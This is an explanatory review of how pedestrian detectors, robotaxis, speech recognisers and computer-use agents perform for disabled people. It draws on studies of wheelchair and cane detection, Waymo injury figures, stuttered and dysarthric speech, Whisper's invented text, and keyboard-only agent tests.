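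*Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2022) trained five detectors on 2,000 public images, mostly from the internet, with labels for children, older people, disabled people and everyone else. All five scored highest on disabled people, at 61 to 68, compared with 37 to 48 for adults classed as non-vulnerable. The disabled group combined people using wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches and canes, so these scores don't show how well the detectors recognised users of each aid. Photographers also often put wheelchair users at the centre of the picture, which may have made them easier to detect.

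In the more recent test, reported in *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on video of graduate students acting as mobility-aid users in a Montreal car park. All seven scored higher on people in self-propelled wheelchairs than on people with no aid. The best, YOLOX, scored 72.2 on wheelchair users and 44.1 on people with no aid, but only 8.8 on cane users, mainly because the detectors confused them with people who had no cane. The detectors are not all recent, since YOLOX dates from 2021 and the newest design from 2024.

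X-World is hard to reconcile with the later tests because its gap persisted after the detector had seen thousands of simulated wheelchair users. This might be because its detector was scored on exact outlines rather than boxes, and because its crowded scenes contained many small, distant figures. The later tests were also easier because Mohr's and Liu's detectors were trained and tested at the same site, with the same cameras and probably many of the same wheelchairs. Those tests show that a detector can learn to find wheelchair users, but not that it will find an unfamiliar wheelchair on an unfamiliar street. Finding the cause of X-World's gap would require training the same detector several times with different numbers of wheelchair users and counting its misses on the same set of street images each time.

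If the problem is mostly missing data, it can be fixed, and a company with its own fleet may already have done so. Thin mobility aids are a harder problem. Mohr's team tried one remedy, teaching the detector a general "person" label alongside the five specific ones. When a cane is hard to distinguish from a crutch, the detector's confidence may split between the two labels, so that neither passes the threshold and the person goes undetected. The general label is meant to prevent this. Adding it cut false alarms for all four sizes of detector. The researchers also credit it with fewer misses, but their table shows fewer misses for two sizes and more for the other two.

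### Posture and hidden legs

The way a person stands also affects whether a detector finds them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians, each labelled with 17 points on the body, such as the knees and wrists, and whether each point was hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22 percent of the pedestrians.

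Hidden legs made the largest difference. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when something covered a hip, knee or ankle than when that joint was visible. The difference was 12 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists and 5 points for the head. The miss rate was also 7 points higher for people with straight, closed legs than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 6 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. People crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Each effect kept the same direction when the researchers removed small, distant figures.

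The study did not test wheelchair users, but its findings suggest that detectors could miss them either less or more often. Seated people have bent knees, which went with fewer misses. But parked cars hide more of a seated person than of a standing one, and the wheelchair's frame may also cover their legs. Kraemer and Benton's police reports mention wheelchairs that drivers could not see, which suggests that human drivers have a similar difficulty. A cane user who waits at the curb with their feet together is in one of the postures that the detectors missed more often.

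The confidence threshold affected miss rates at least as much as posture did. One version of YOLOv12, a 2025 detector with no special training on pedestrians, missed 5.5 percent of people when the researchers kept every box it drew and 51 percent when they kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75. With the same change, the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on pedestrian images, rose from 1.2 to 10.8 percent. Cascade R-CNN also showed the smallest differences between postures, and in this study detectors that missed fewer people tended to have smaller differences. A detector's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, and the thresholds used in commercial driverless cars are not public.

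### From camera images to a moving car

All of these detectors worked from single camera images. Many driverless cars, including Waymo's, also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Lidar returns a cluster of points from a wheelchair whether or not the software was trained on wheelchairs. The car can treat that cluster as an obstacle and brake, even if the camera's detector has not recognised the wheelchair. The research scores, such as the 22.5 on wheelchair users in X-World, therefore do not show how often a robotaxi would miss a wheelchair user.

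A car also takes many images of the same person, so a detector that misses someone in one image may find them in the next, a fraction of a second later. The benefit is limited because successive images are alike. A wheelchair user who is hard to detect behind a parked van will stay hard to detect until they come out from behind it, and by then the car may be close.

Extra sensors help a car detect people more than they help it recognise a disability or predict what someone will do. A thin cane reflects few laser pulses at a distance, so lidar may not reveal that a pedestrian is blind. It also does not show whether a person in a wheelchair will wait, cross or turn back. Cars that rely mainly on cameras have fewer other sensors to detect what the cameras miss, and the research results are more relevant to them. However, their makers train on private data that may include many more wheelchair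 users than the public datasets do.

Waymo has released a large set of its own driving recordings, including lidar, for outside researchers to use. Liu and colleagues note that this and similar collections label pedestrians, cars and cyclists without distinguishing people who use mobility aids. To measure how well a detector recognises wheelchair users in those recordings, an outside researcher would first have to go through the images to find and label those users.

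### Close calls on the street

In 2026 CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos covering hundreds of incidents with Waymo cars. According to SFist, a news site that summarised the investigation, San Francisco residents had reported close calls involving wheelchair users, other pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren and crossing guards. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

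Both sides can be right. As with the delivery robots, we can't tell from complaints how often problems occur. The complaints do show that wheelchair users encounter these cars at close range and are sometimes alarmed. But we can't tell whether the car failed to detect the person, predicted their path wrongly, or did both correctly and drove close to them anyway.

*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes an experiment by Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who repeatedly tried to use a marked crosswalk on his own street. In one week he recorded more than a dozen Waymos that did not stop for him. Fowler would step out, look at the car and wait to see whether it would yield. A blind pedestrian cannot watch the car this way, and someone in a low wheelchair may have to move further into the road to see past parked cars.

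A year later, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt busy streets. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) also quotes Marc Schreiber, who was on a crosswalk when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. The car didn't touch him and had very likely detected him, but its timing relied on the prediction that he would keep going.

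Most pedestrians who start crossing will keep going. That prediction is less reliable for a wheelchair user who finds the far curb ramp blocked and has to reverse, as Emily Ackerman might have done in Pittsburgh, or for a cane user who loses the line of the crossing and turns. It can also fail for a child. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a crosswalk in San Francisco's Noe Valley, and her father said that a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, Maxwell (2026) reports that the company said the car would not have hit her. The car did stop, so the system may have worked, and both accounts can be accurate.

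The cars' recordings could show what happened in each case, but companies have had little obligation to share them. In 2024, after school crossing guards described near misses with Waymos, NBC Bay Area reported that driverless-car companies did not have to disclose close calls.

### Waymo's pedestrian injury figures

Injuries are better documented. Waymo reports that by the end of 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and had been in 5 crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company calculates that average human drivers would have been in 66 such crashes over the same distance, so its cars had 92 percent fewer.

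The figure of 66 for human drivers is an estimate. Waymo's researchers started from police crash records for the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They then raised the number to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police. That correction comes from national data and may not fit each city, but only a very large error could bring 66 down to near 5. Waymo counts its own crashes under a stricter rule, since it must report any contact in which someone alleges an injury.

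Outsiders have mostly found Waymo's safety record credible. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review, examined 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them, and that the pattern was consistent with the company's safety claims. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that streets have not become safer where the cars operate. In San Francisco, traffic injuries went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. Streetsblog NYC reports the rise in injuries as 2.6 percent, but its own figures give 0.4 percent. These totals are evidence against the idea that robotaxis have already transformed road safety, but they have little bearing on whether each robotaxi is safer than the car it replaces, because they depend mainly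 on human drivers, who still make most of the trips.

These results weren't measured separately for disabled people. Waymo sorts its crashes into eleven types and groups all pedestrians in one. No robotaxi company appears to publish separate results for pedestrians who use wheelchairs or canes. The 92 percent reduction could apply fully to them, or it could be an average of a smaller reduction for them and a larger one for other pedestrians.

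The comparison also leaves out some events that matter to people who use wheelchairs and canes. It includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, to match the way police records count vehicles. It does not count close calls, or injuries to someone whose wheelchair tips over as they swerve away from the car, if nothing touches the car.

Separate figures for wheelchair users would not yet be very informative, because the expected number of injuries is so small. Kraemer and Benton counted 528 deaths of pedestrians in wheelchairs over seven years, about 1.5 percent of the roughly 5,000 pedestrian deaths a year in the United States during that period. If wheelchair users make up the same share of injured pedestrians, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have injured about one. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers for wheelchair users, they would have a better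 than one in three chance of reaching the end of 2025 without injuring any.

A record of zero injuries would be convincing only if about three had been expected, because luck alone would then produce zero less than one time in twenty. For that many to be expected, Waymo's cars would need to drive roughly 500 million miles, three times their total at the end of 2025. Even then, the result would cover wheelchair users only as a single group, and it would leave out the blind pedestrians whose canes the detectors recognise least reliably.

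## How do voice systems fail people whose speech is atypical?

Researchers have tested voice systems with disabled people much more directly than they have tested driverless cars, and the tests have covered both commercial products and research models. Faults in voice systems are also easier to locate, because a spoken command passes through several programs in turn and researchers can measure some of them separately.

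The most detailed account comes from Apple. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed 61 Americans who stutter, collected recordings from 91 people, and ran the recordings through Apple's speech software. The scores are for 2022 software, but its basic design is still common. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, describe much the same design and mention that some newer systems go straight from speech to speech without a written transcript.

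### From wake word to action

Suppose someone says "Alexa, turn off the stove". The command goes through five steps, and atypical speech can break each of them.

1. Wake word. The device does nothing until it detects a set phrase. A person who blocks on the first vowel of "Alexa", or repeats it, may not get past this step. In Lea's survey, 48 percent said wake words always or often worked for them, and 13 percent said rarely or never.
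2. End-of-speech detection. Software estimates whether the speaker has finished. A silent block or very slow speech can look like the end of the command, so that only "turn off the" goes forward.
3. Transcription. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words. A repeated syllable can come out as an extra word, and a slurred word as a different one.
4. Interpretation. Another program works out what the speaker wants done. It can often recover from an untidy transcript, but not from one in which "off" has become "on".
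5. Action. The device carries out the command, asks a question or reports that it did not understand. A wrong action is harder to undo for someone whose next command may fail too.

Lea's team measured both transcription errors and wrong interpretations, which shows how much the fourth step repairs. For the 22 people with severe stutters, the word error rate was 49.2 percent, but the software chose the wrong action for only 18.4 percent of commands. For the 44 with moderate stutters, the figures were 13.6 and 7.3 percent. For the 25 with mild stutters, both were about 5 percent. The researchers would expect a similar word error rate for fluent speakers, so people with mild stutters could probably use the assistant as it was.

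### Cut off in the middle of a sentence

Apple's software continually estimated how likely it was that the speaker had finished, based partly on how long they had been silent and partly on whether their last word was a likely ending. It stopped listening when this estimate passed a threshold, rather than after a fixed length of silence.

At its standard threshold for deciding that a speaker has finished, a voice system cut off 3 percent of commands from the general public but 23.8 percent from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. Seven of the 41 lost the end of more than half of their commands. The problem was worst for people who often had blocks, when a speaker is stuck and can't get a sound out. One survey respondent said being cut off "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

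The researchers then calculated higher thresholds from recordings of 50 other people who stutter and tested those thresholds on the same 41 people. A higher threshold cuts off fewer people but makes everyone wait longer for a reply.

| Threshold set for | Commands cut off | Median delay after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
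| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The "moderate" threshold gave people who stutter about the same protection that the general public already had, but it added 1.7 seconds to each command. Fluent speakers would probably find that delay irritating, so developers should let each user choose the setting rather than withhold it.

Some phones avoid the trade-off by listening for as long as the user holds down a button. All 27 survey respondents whose devices offered this rated it useful, and 14 called it extremely useful. The feature is less useful to people who cannot hold down a button, including some whose dysarthria comes from cerebral palsy.

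People with aphasia have the same problem when they pause to search for a word. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial transcription services. Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, so they switched to a continuous mode. That was a fair way to test transcription, but Microsoft's score therefore leaves out a failure that customers using the default setting would have experienced.

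### What word error rate counts

To calculate a word error rate, researchers line up the system's transcript with a correct one, known as the reference, and count the differences:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (added words), and N the number of words in the reference. "Turn off the stove" has four words, so each error adds 25 percentage points.

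| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to to turn off the the stove | 0 | 0 | 3 | 75% | Kept |
| turn off stove | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | Kept |
| turn on the stove | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | Reversed |

The first transcript scores three times worse than the last, but only the last would cause a system to leave a stove on. The formula gives every word the same weight, whether it is "the" or "off".

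This matters especially for stuttering, because so many of the errors look harmless. In Lea's recordings of the 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, 81 percent of the recogniser's errors were insertions, mostly linked to repeated syllables and words. Blocks had little effect on word error rate, although they were the main cause of cut-offs. A company that tracked only word error rate on complete recordings could therefore improve its score while its assistant kept cutting off people who block.

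### Commercial recognisers and slurred speech

Dysarthria is harder for a recogniser than most stuttering because the sounds themselves change. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial systems on September 17 and 18, 2025. Four were conventional recognisers and four were multimodal models, which are language models that accept sound as well as text. The recordings came from TORGO, a public collection, and contained 732 sentences and phrases from eight people, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. TORGO classes the dysarthria of two speakers as mild, two as moderate and four as severe.

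These are the average word error rates, in percent, with no special instructions to the models:

| System | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
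| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

For mild dysarthria, seven of the eight systems got fewer than 5 percent of words wrong, the usual benchmark for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every system got more than half the words wrong on average. The two best scores on severe speech came from conventional recognisers, although multimodal models might be expected to guess unclear words from context.

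Error rates varied widely around the averages, both between speakers and from one sentence to the next. Across the eight systems, one speaker in the severe group had an average error rate of 49 percent and another had 78 percent. On severe speech, the systems transcribed 10 percent of sentences perfectly and scored the maximum error on 28 percent, so a user would have little idea which sentences a system would transcribe correctly.

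Some of the wrong transcripts were fluent, which makes the errors harder to catch. When one speaker said "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o produced "The soldiers have lost." GPT-4o wrote in a language other than English on 38 of the 284 severe recordings, and GPT-4o Mini did so on 54. One transcript of "Usually minus several buttons" looks like Welsh.

A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word fixed most of the language switching. It lowered GPT-4o's error rate on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1 to 54.5 percent, and a longer instruction lowered it to 52.9 percent. Neither instruction consistently helped the Gemini models, and the longer one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on moderately dysarthric speech from 22.5 to 27.1 percent.

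Alsayegh and Masood capped the error rate of each sentence at 100 percent because one extreme transcript would otherwise have dominated the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash once got stuck in a loop and wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, an error rate of roughly 50,000 percent.

They also checked whether high error rates exaggerated the damage, as in the stove example, and found that they usually did not. Of 1,857 transcripts with an error rate of at least 50 percent, an automatic measure of meaning rated only 23 as close to what the speaker had said. With slurred speech, a very high error rate nearly always means the message was lost, but a transcript with a low error rate can still reverse a command.

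Two or four speakers cannot represent everyone with a given severity of dysarthria, and companies have released newer models since September 2025. The test also left out anything shorter than three words, including "stop" and "help", which some users may need most.

### Dementia and spoken commands

Cohn and colleagues had 83 older adults read the same commands aloud to Amazon's Alexa over a video call. Thirty had no cognitive impairment, 28 had mild impairment and 25 had dementia. The researchers ran 29 of the commands through the small and medium versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so their results do not measure how well Alexa's own recogniser performed.

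After allowing for age, education and other differences, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people without impairment. Mild impairment made no detectable difference. The gap was smaller with the medium model than with the small one, which suggests that part of it comes from using a recogniser small enough to run on a laptop. Families therefore have to weigh accuracy against privacy, because running the software at home keeps the recordings private.

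People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and errors were more common when speech was quieter or the voice was unsteady. People with dementia were at the greatest disadvantage when giving commands to household devices, such as lights.

The real gap is probably larger in everyday use at home. Participants read the commands aloud, which is easier than remembering them, and the researchers excluded four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the full sentences. At home, people would also forget the wording, start over and hesitate for longer.

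### Stuttered speech has two correct transcripts

Word error rate depends on the reference transcript, and stuttered speech has two reasonable ones. If a person says "I I want to uhmm go", a verbatim reference keeps all of it, while an intended reference keeps only "I want to go". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, argue that researchers should say which one they use, because the choice can change which system scores best.

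They tested 11 recognisers on 3,430 samples of interviews with people who stutter and scored every transcript both ways. Four of the results show the effect:

| Recogniser | Error rate, intended | Rank | Error rate, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% | 3 | 28.3% | 6 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

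Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words already transcribed, which favours smooth sentences. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it tends to keep repetitions. The NVIDIA models were trained on largely the same data, so the difference probably comes from their design.

Neither design handles every case. When a speaker said "I had the th the th th therapy", Canary wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", which is wrong by both references.

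The right reference transcript depends on what it is for. A speech therapist needs the repetitions, but a person dictating a text message usually doesn't want them. One of Lea's respondents complained that "all my disfluencies are written down". The message made no sense, so they had to type it instead. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of the same sentence, and all six preferred the one with every filler, fragment and repetition removed. The group was small, though, and some participants thought a fuller transcript could help track progress in therapy.

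Automatic tidying can change what people say. Muhammad, Djuliansah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* that Indonesian often forms plurals by repeating a word. "Sapi" means cow and "sapi-sapi" means cows, so software that deletes every repetition would turn these plurals into singulars.

Scoring by meaning isn't reliable on short phrases. Toyin and colleagues found that BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, scored "your your bullet" at 0.84 out of 1 against "you're a bully". Alsayegh and Masood also used BERTScore, in a form that spreads the scores more widely.

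### Words that nobody said

Some transcripts contain whole sentences that the speaker never said. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice. They looked for passages that differed between the two transcripts, since invented text tends to change from run to run. They then checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. This method would miss any invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

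Researchers judged 38 percent of the passages that Whisper invented to be harmful. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Whisper ended other transcripts with "Thank you for watching!", a phrase it may have learned from video captions.

Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long stretches without speech, which are typical of aphasia. This is probably because it predicts each word from both the audio and the words it has already written. During a silence, the audio provides little information, so Whisper relies more on its previous words and continues the sentence with words the speaker never said.

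Mei and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, checked again for invented text, using transcripts from October 2023. They found 56 cases, all from Whisper and none from the other five services. Of these, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia. Those recordings made up about 70 percent of the total, so they would have contained about 39 of the cases if the cases had been spread evenly. The researchers hand-checked only some of the transcripts, so the true number of cases may be higher.

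Invented text barely affects an average word error rate, but it can do real damage in a medical record. In one example, a speaker described falling ill, and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". OpenAI had promoted Whisper as approaching "human level robustness and accuracy", according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024). More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described invented text to the reporters. Mei and colleagues cite the same investigation's finding that a medical note-taking tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor's visits. It is unknown how many of those records contain invented text.

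The fault has outlasted the 2023 software. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9 percent on a different set of such recordings. They identified patterns in Whisper's internal activity that went with invented text, and adjusted that activity while the model was running. This cut the rate to 27.3 percent but made transcripts of real speech slightly worse. Recordings without speech are an extreme case, so these figures don't show how often Whisper invents text when someone pauses.

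*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that times each word more precisely. Its developers tested it on the aphasia recordings that had caused trouble in Koenecke's study. It produced no harmful inventions, although it repeated itself in a loop on 10 recordings. That is encouraging, but these recordings were chosen because the original failed on them, so they can't show whether the modified version fails on others. Newer kinds of model can also fail, as GPT-4o's sentences in other languages and Gemini's 4,019 words show.

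### Remedies and their measured gains

General progress in speech recognition helps people with atypical speech, but slowly. When Lea's team ran its recordings through archived versions of Apple's recogniser, the word error rate fell from 29.5 percent with the autumn 2017 version to 19.9 percent with the spring 2022 version.

Targeted changes worked faster. The researchers used recordings of 50 people who stutter to adjust a few settings so that the recogniser favoured likely phrases and added fewer extra words. For the 41 people in the test group, the error rate fell from 25.4 to 12.4 percent. Removing improbable repetitions from the transcript lowered it to 9.9 percent, and the share of commands that led to the wrong action fell from 10.4 to 5.4 percent. About a third of the group still had error rates above 10 percent, one of the limits researchers have suggested for a usable assistant.

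Further training on atypical speech can produce larger gains, at least in tests. Muhammad and colleagues had no recordings of stuttered Indonesian, so they generated some with a speech synthesiser and used them to train a version of Whisper. Its error rate on stuttered speech fell from 81.8 to 12.6 percent, and it also improved on fluent speech. However, the test recordings were also synthetic, and they included repetitions, stretched sounds and fillers but no blocks. The model may therefore have learned to recognise synthetic stuttering rather than the way people stutter. Projects that collect real atypical speech exist partly to solve this problem.

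Another approach corrects the recogniser's transcript without changing the recogniser. In *STEAMROLLER*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several copies of GPT-4o propose corrections while another reviewed them, for up to three rounds. Their system then read the result aloud in an imitation of the speaker's voice. Averaged over three English recognisers, the word error rate fell from about 28 to 18 percent. In a trial with 23 people who stutter, the rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points for those with moderate or severe stutters and by about 3 for those with mild ones. Short exchanges took about three seconds to process, which is slow for conversation. The system also works from the transcript, so it has little evidence of an error when the recogniser has produced a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

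A personal model adapts the recogniser to one person's voice. Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier research in which this reduced word error rates for dysarthric speech by about 37 percent. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 52 percent to 33 percent, or about one word in three. Techniques have improved since, and people with more recordings can gain more. But recording is tiring for people who find speech an effort, and a person with ALS may need to repeat it as their speech changes. A personal model on someone's phone also doesn't help when they ring a company whose system isn't adapted to their voice.

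Confirmation addresses the stove problem because the device says what it is about to do and waits for approval. None of these studies measured how many wrong actions that would prevent, but a rough calculation illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose a device misinterprets 18 of every 100 commands, about the rate for severe stutters in Lea's recordings, and recognises a spoken "yes" or "no" correctly 90% of the time. Wrong actions would fall from 18 to about 2, but the device would also reject about 8 of the 82 commands it had interpreted correctly, and the user would have to speak at least 100 more times.

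Confirming every command aloud is a lot to ask of users, since 22 percent of the survey respondents who knew about voice assistants said speaking took too much physical effort. It makes more sense for a system to ask for confirmation only when a mistake could be dangerous or expensive, and to accept a button press or a gesture as an answer.

The remaining remedy is to offer an alternative to speech. Apple and Amazon let people type commands to their assistants, which avoids the first three steps. Several of Lea's respondents said they would keep typing even if a system understood them perfectly. But for some people with dysarthria who cannot use their hands, voice control is the only practical way to operate a device, and aphasia often affects writing as well as speech. Typing therefore works best as an addition to better recognition.

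### Telephone agents and relay calls

There is much less evidence about AI agents that answer company phones or take orders. Very few published accounts describe such an agent failing an identified disabled caller, and the closest evidence concerns human staff and older automated systems.

Many deaf people call companies through a relay service. In a video relay call, the caller signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the company and signs back its replies. TDIforAccess (2026) and nine other organisations, most of them concerned with deafness or blindness, told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that this causes delays and misunderstandings in customer service calls, partly because the interpreter knows nothing about the company or the reason for the call. FCC rules let relay services take more than two minutes to answer up to 20 percent of video calls. The organisations' filing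 does not report a case involving an AI agent.

Companies have turned relay callers away before. The National Association of the Deaf reports that the FCC has had to remind businesses that they can't refuse relay orders if they take telephone orders from the public. The FCC had also warned that fraudsters were posing as deaf callers to place orders with stolen cards, which may have made businesses more suspicious of genuine deaf callers.

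An old slide in Gallaudet University's *A New IVR Issue* describes an automated call that the recipient must accept by pressing a key. A deaf person who doesn't hear the request won't press the key, so the system never connects them.

An AI agent would probably recognise a relay interpreter's words easily, because interpreters usually have typical speech. Timing is more likely to cause problems. After the agent asks a question, the interpreter signs it, the caller answers and the interpreter puts the answer into English. Meanwhile, the agent receives several seconds of silence, much as it would when a person who stutters is blocking. If it repeats the question or ends the call, the caller has to start again, possibly after another wait for an interpreter.

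Text chat solves this for only some deaf customers. The organisations explain that many deaf Americans' first language is American Sign Language, which has its own grammar, so written English can be a second language for them. They want companies to offer video calls with staff who sign.

The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that these agents work well. Bystanders can see a robot blocking a curb ramp, but usually only the company has a recording of a failed call. The caller may not know whether the voice was a person's. According to the filing, blind people often phone customer service because a company's website or app doesn't work for them. For these callers, a failed call can remove the last way of getting help.

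## What goes wrong when computer-use agents serve people who rely on assistive technology?

A computer-use agent could spare blind people some of the phone calls they make because a website doesn't work with their screen reader. It can be especially useful where a screen reader works badly, but that is also where a blind person finds it hardest to check what it has done.

### How an agent operates a computer

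The agent works in a loop. Software captures the state of the screen and sends it to an AI model, along with the user's instruction and a record of recent actions. The model returns one action, such as clicking a button. The software carries it out, then repeats the loop until the model marks the task as done or the agent reaches its step limit.

The model can receive the screen as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the items on the screen. With a screenshot, the model has to work out what each shape is and where to click. The tree gives each item a role, such as button or checkbox, a name, such as "Save", and a state, such as ticked or unavailable. Operating systems and browsers provide this tree mainly for screen readers. Many agents use both, because a screenshot shows a button that a developer forgot to label, while the tree gives the exact name of a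 control that the model might misread in a picture.

Setting a custom margin in Microsoft Word shows how differently people and agents work. A sighted person clicks Layout, then Margins, then Custom Margins at the bottom of the menu, and types a number. The text moves on the page as soon as they confirm the number.

To change a document's margins, a screen-reader user presses a key to reach the row of tabs and moves along it, listening to each name until they hear "Layout". They step through the controls to Margins, open the menu, and move down past Normal, Narrow and the other presets to reach the dialog box, where they press Tab to move between fields. Someone who knows the shortcut can skip most of this, but anyone else has to listen to the items along the way. "It's all linear. Line by line, character by character," a blind IT professional said on a call with the American Council of the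 Blind, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

An agent usually works more like the sighted person. It clicks Layout, receives a new screenshot or tree, clicks Margins, and so on.

Because agents and screen readers can rely on the same accessibility tree, companies that want agents to use their websites have a new reason to label their buttons. That could help blind people, but a long description written for an agent could be tedious to listen to. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, argues that the effect could go either way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a discussion paper on AI in October 2026. The discussion paper puts accessibility for people first and warns against adapting ARIA, the standard for these labels, to suit agents, according to Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era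 Paper* (2026).

### A11y-CUA: the same tasks without a mouse

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues (*A11y-CUA Dataset*, 2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 tasks on Windows computers. The tasks included adding a frying pan to a shopping cart, making a chart in Excel and closing a frozen browser.

The sighted participants worked mainly by mouse, succeeded at 99 percent of tasks and took 92 seconds on average. The blind and low-vision participants used only the keyboard, succeeded at about 85 percent and took 211 seconds. They pressed about 180 keys per task, and nearly three quarters of those moved the focus, the point on the screen where the next key press takes effect. None of them managed to record a chosen area of the screen, because it required complicated shortcuts they didn't know, while all eight sighted participants did it by dragging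 the mouse.

The researchers then gave the tasks to agents running on two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These are the shares of tasks that each completed:

| Condition | What the agent could use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Mouse and keyboard, whole screen | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Keyboard only | Keyboard, whole screen | 41.7% | 0% |
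| Magnified | Mouse and keyboard, part of the screen at 150% | 28.3% | 0% |

Claude completed 47 of the 60 tasks by default, 25 with the keyboard only and 17 with magnification. Its average time rose from 325 seconds by default to 651 with the keyboard only and 1,072 with magnification. Even with the mouse and the whole screen, Claude was slower and somewhat less successful than the blind and low-vision participants were on their own, although waiting five minutes for an agent may still be easier than pressing 180 keys.

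With only a keyboard, Claude completed nine of the 12 tasks that involved operating the system, such as closing a program, but only one of the 12 that involved audio or video. It tracked the keyboard focus poorly, and after a dialog box opened it often kept sending key presses to the wrong program. Blind participants usually corrected a mistake on the spot, whereas Claude often repeated a long series of steps or started again. In the magnified condition, the control Claude needed was often just outside the visible area, and it could not determine which way to move. Qwen gave click positions for the full screen instead of the magnified part, so its clicks landed in the wrong places.

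### What the drop means

An agent can help someone who relies on a keyboard without using one itself. If it sets a document's margin correctly, the document is the same whether the agent clicked or pressed keys. The default score of 78.3 percent is therefore a better guide than 41.7 percent for a person who only wants the result, and the fall between the two scores does not mean that agents are half as useful to blind people.

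The keyboard-only condition also did not closely match real screen-reader use. The NVDA screen reader was running, but the agent received full-screen images and could not use NVDA's speech or the accessibility tree. It worked much like a sighted person using only a keyboard. Access to the tree might have raised its score.

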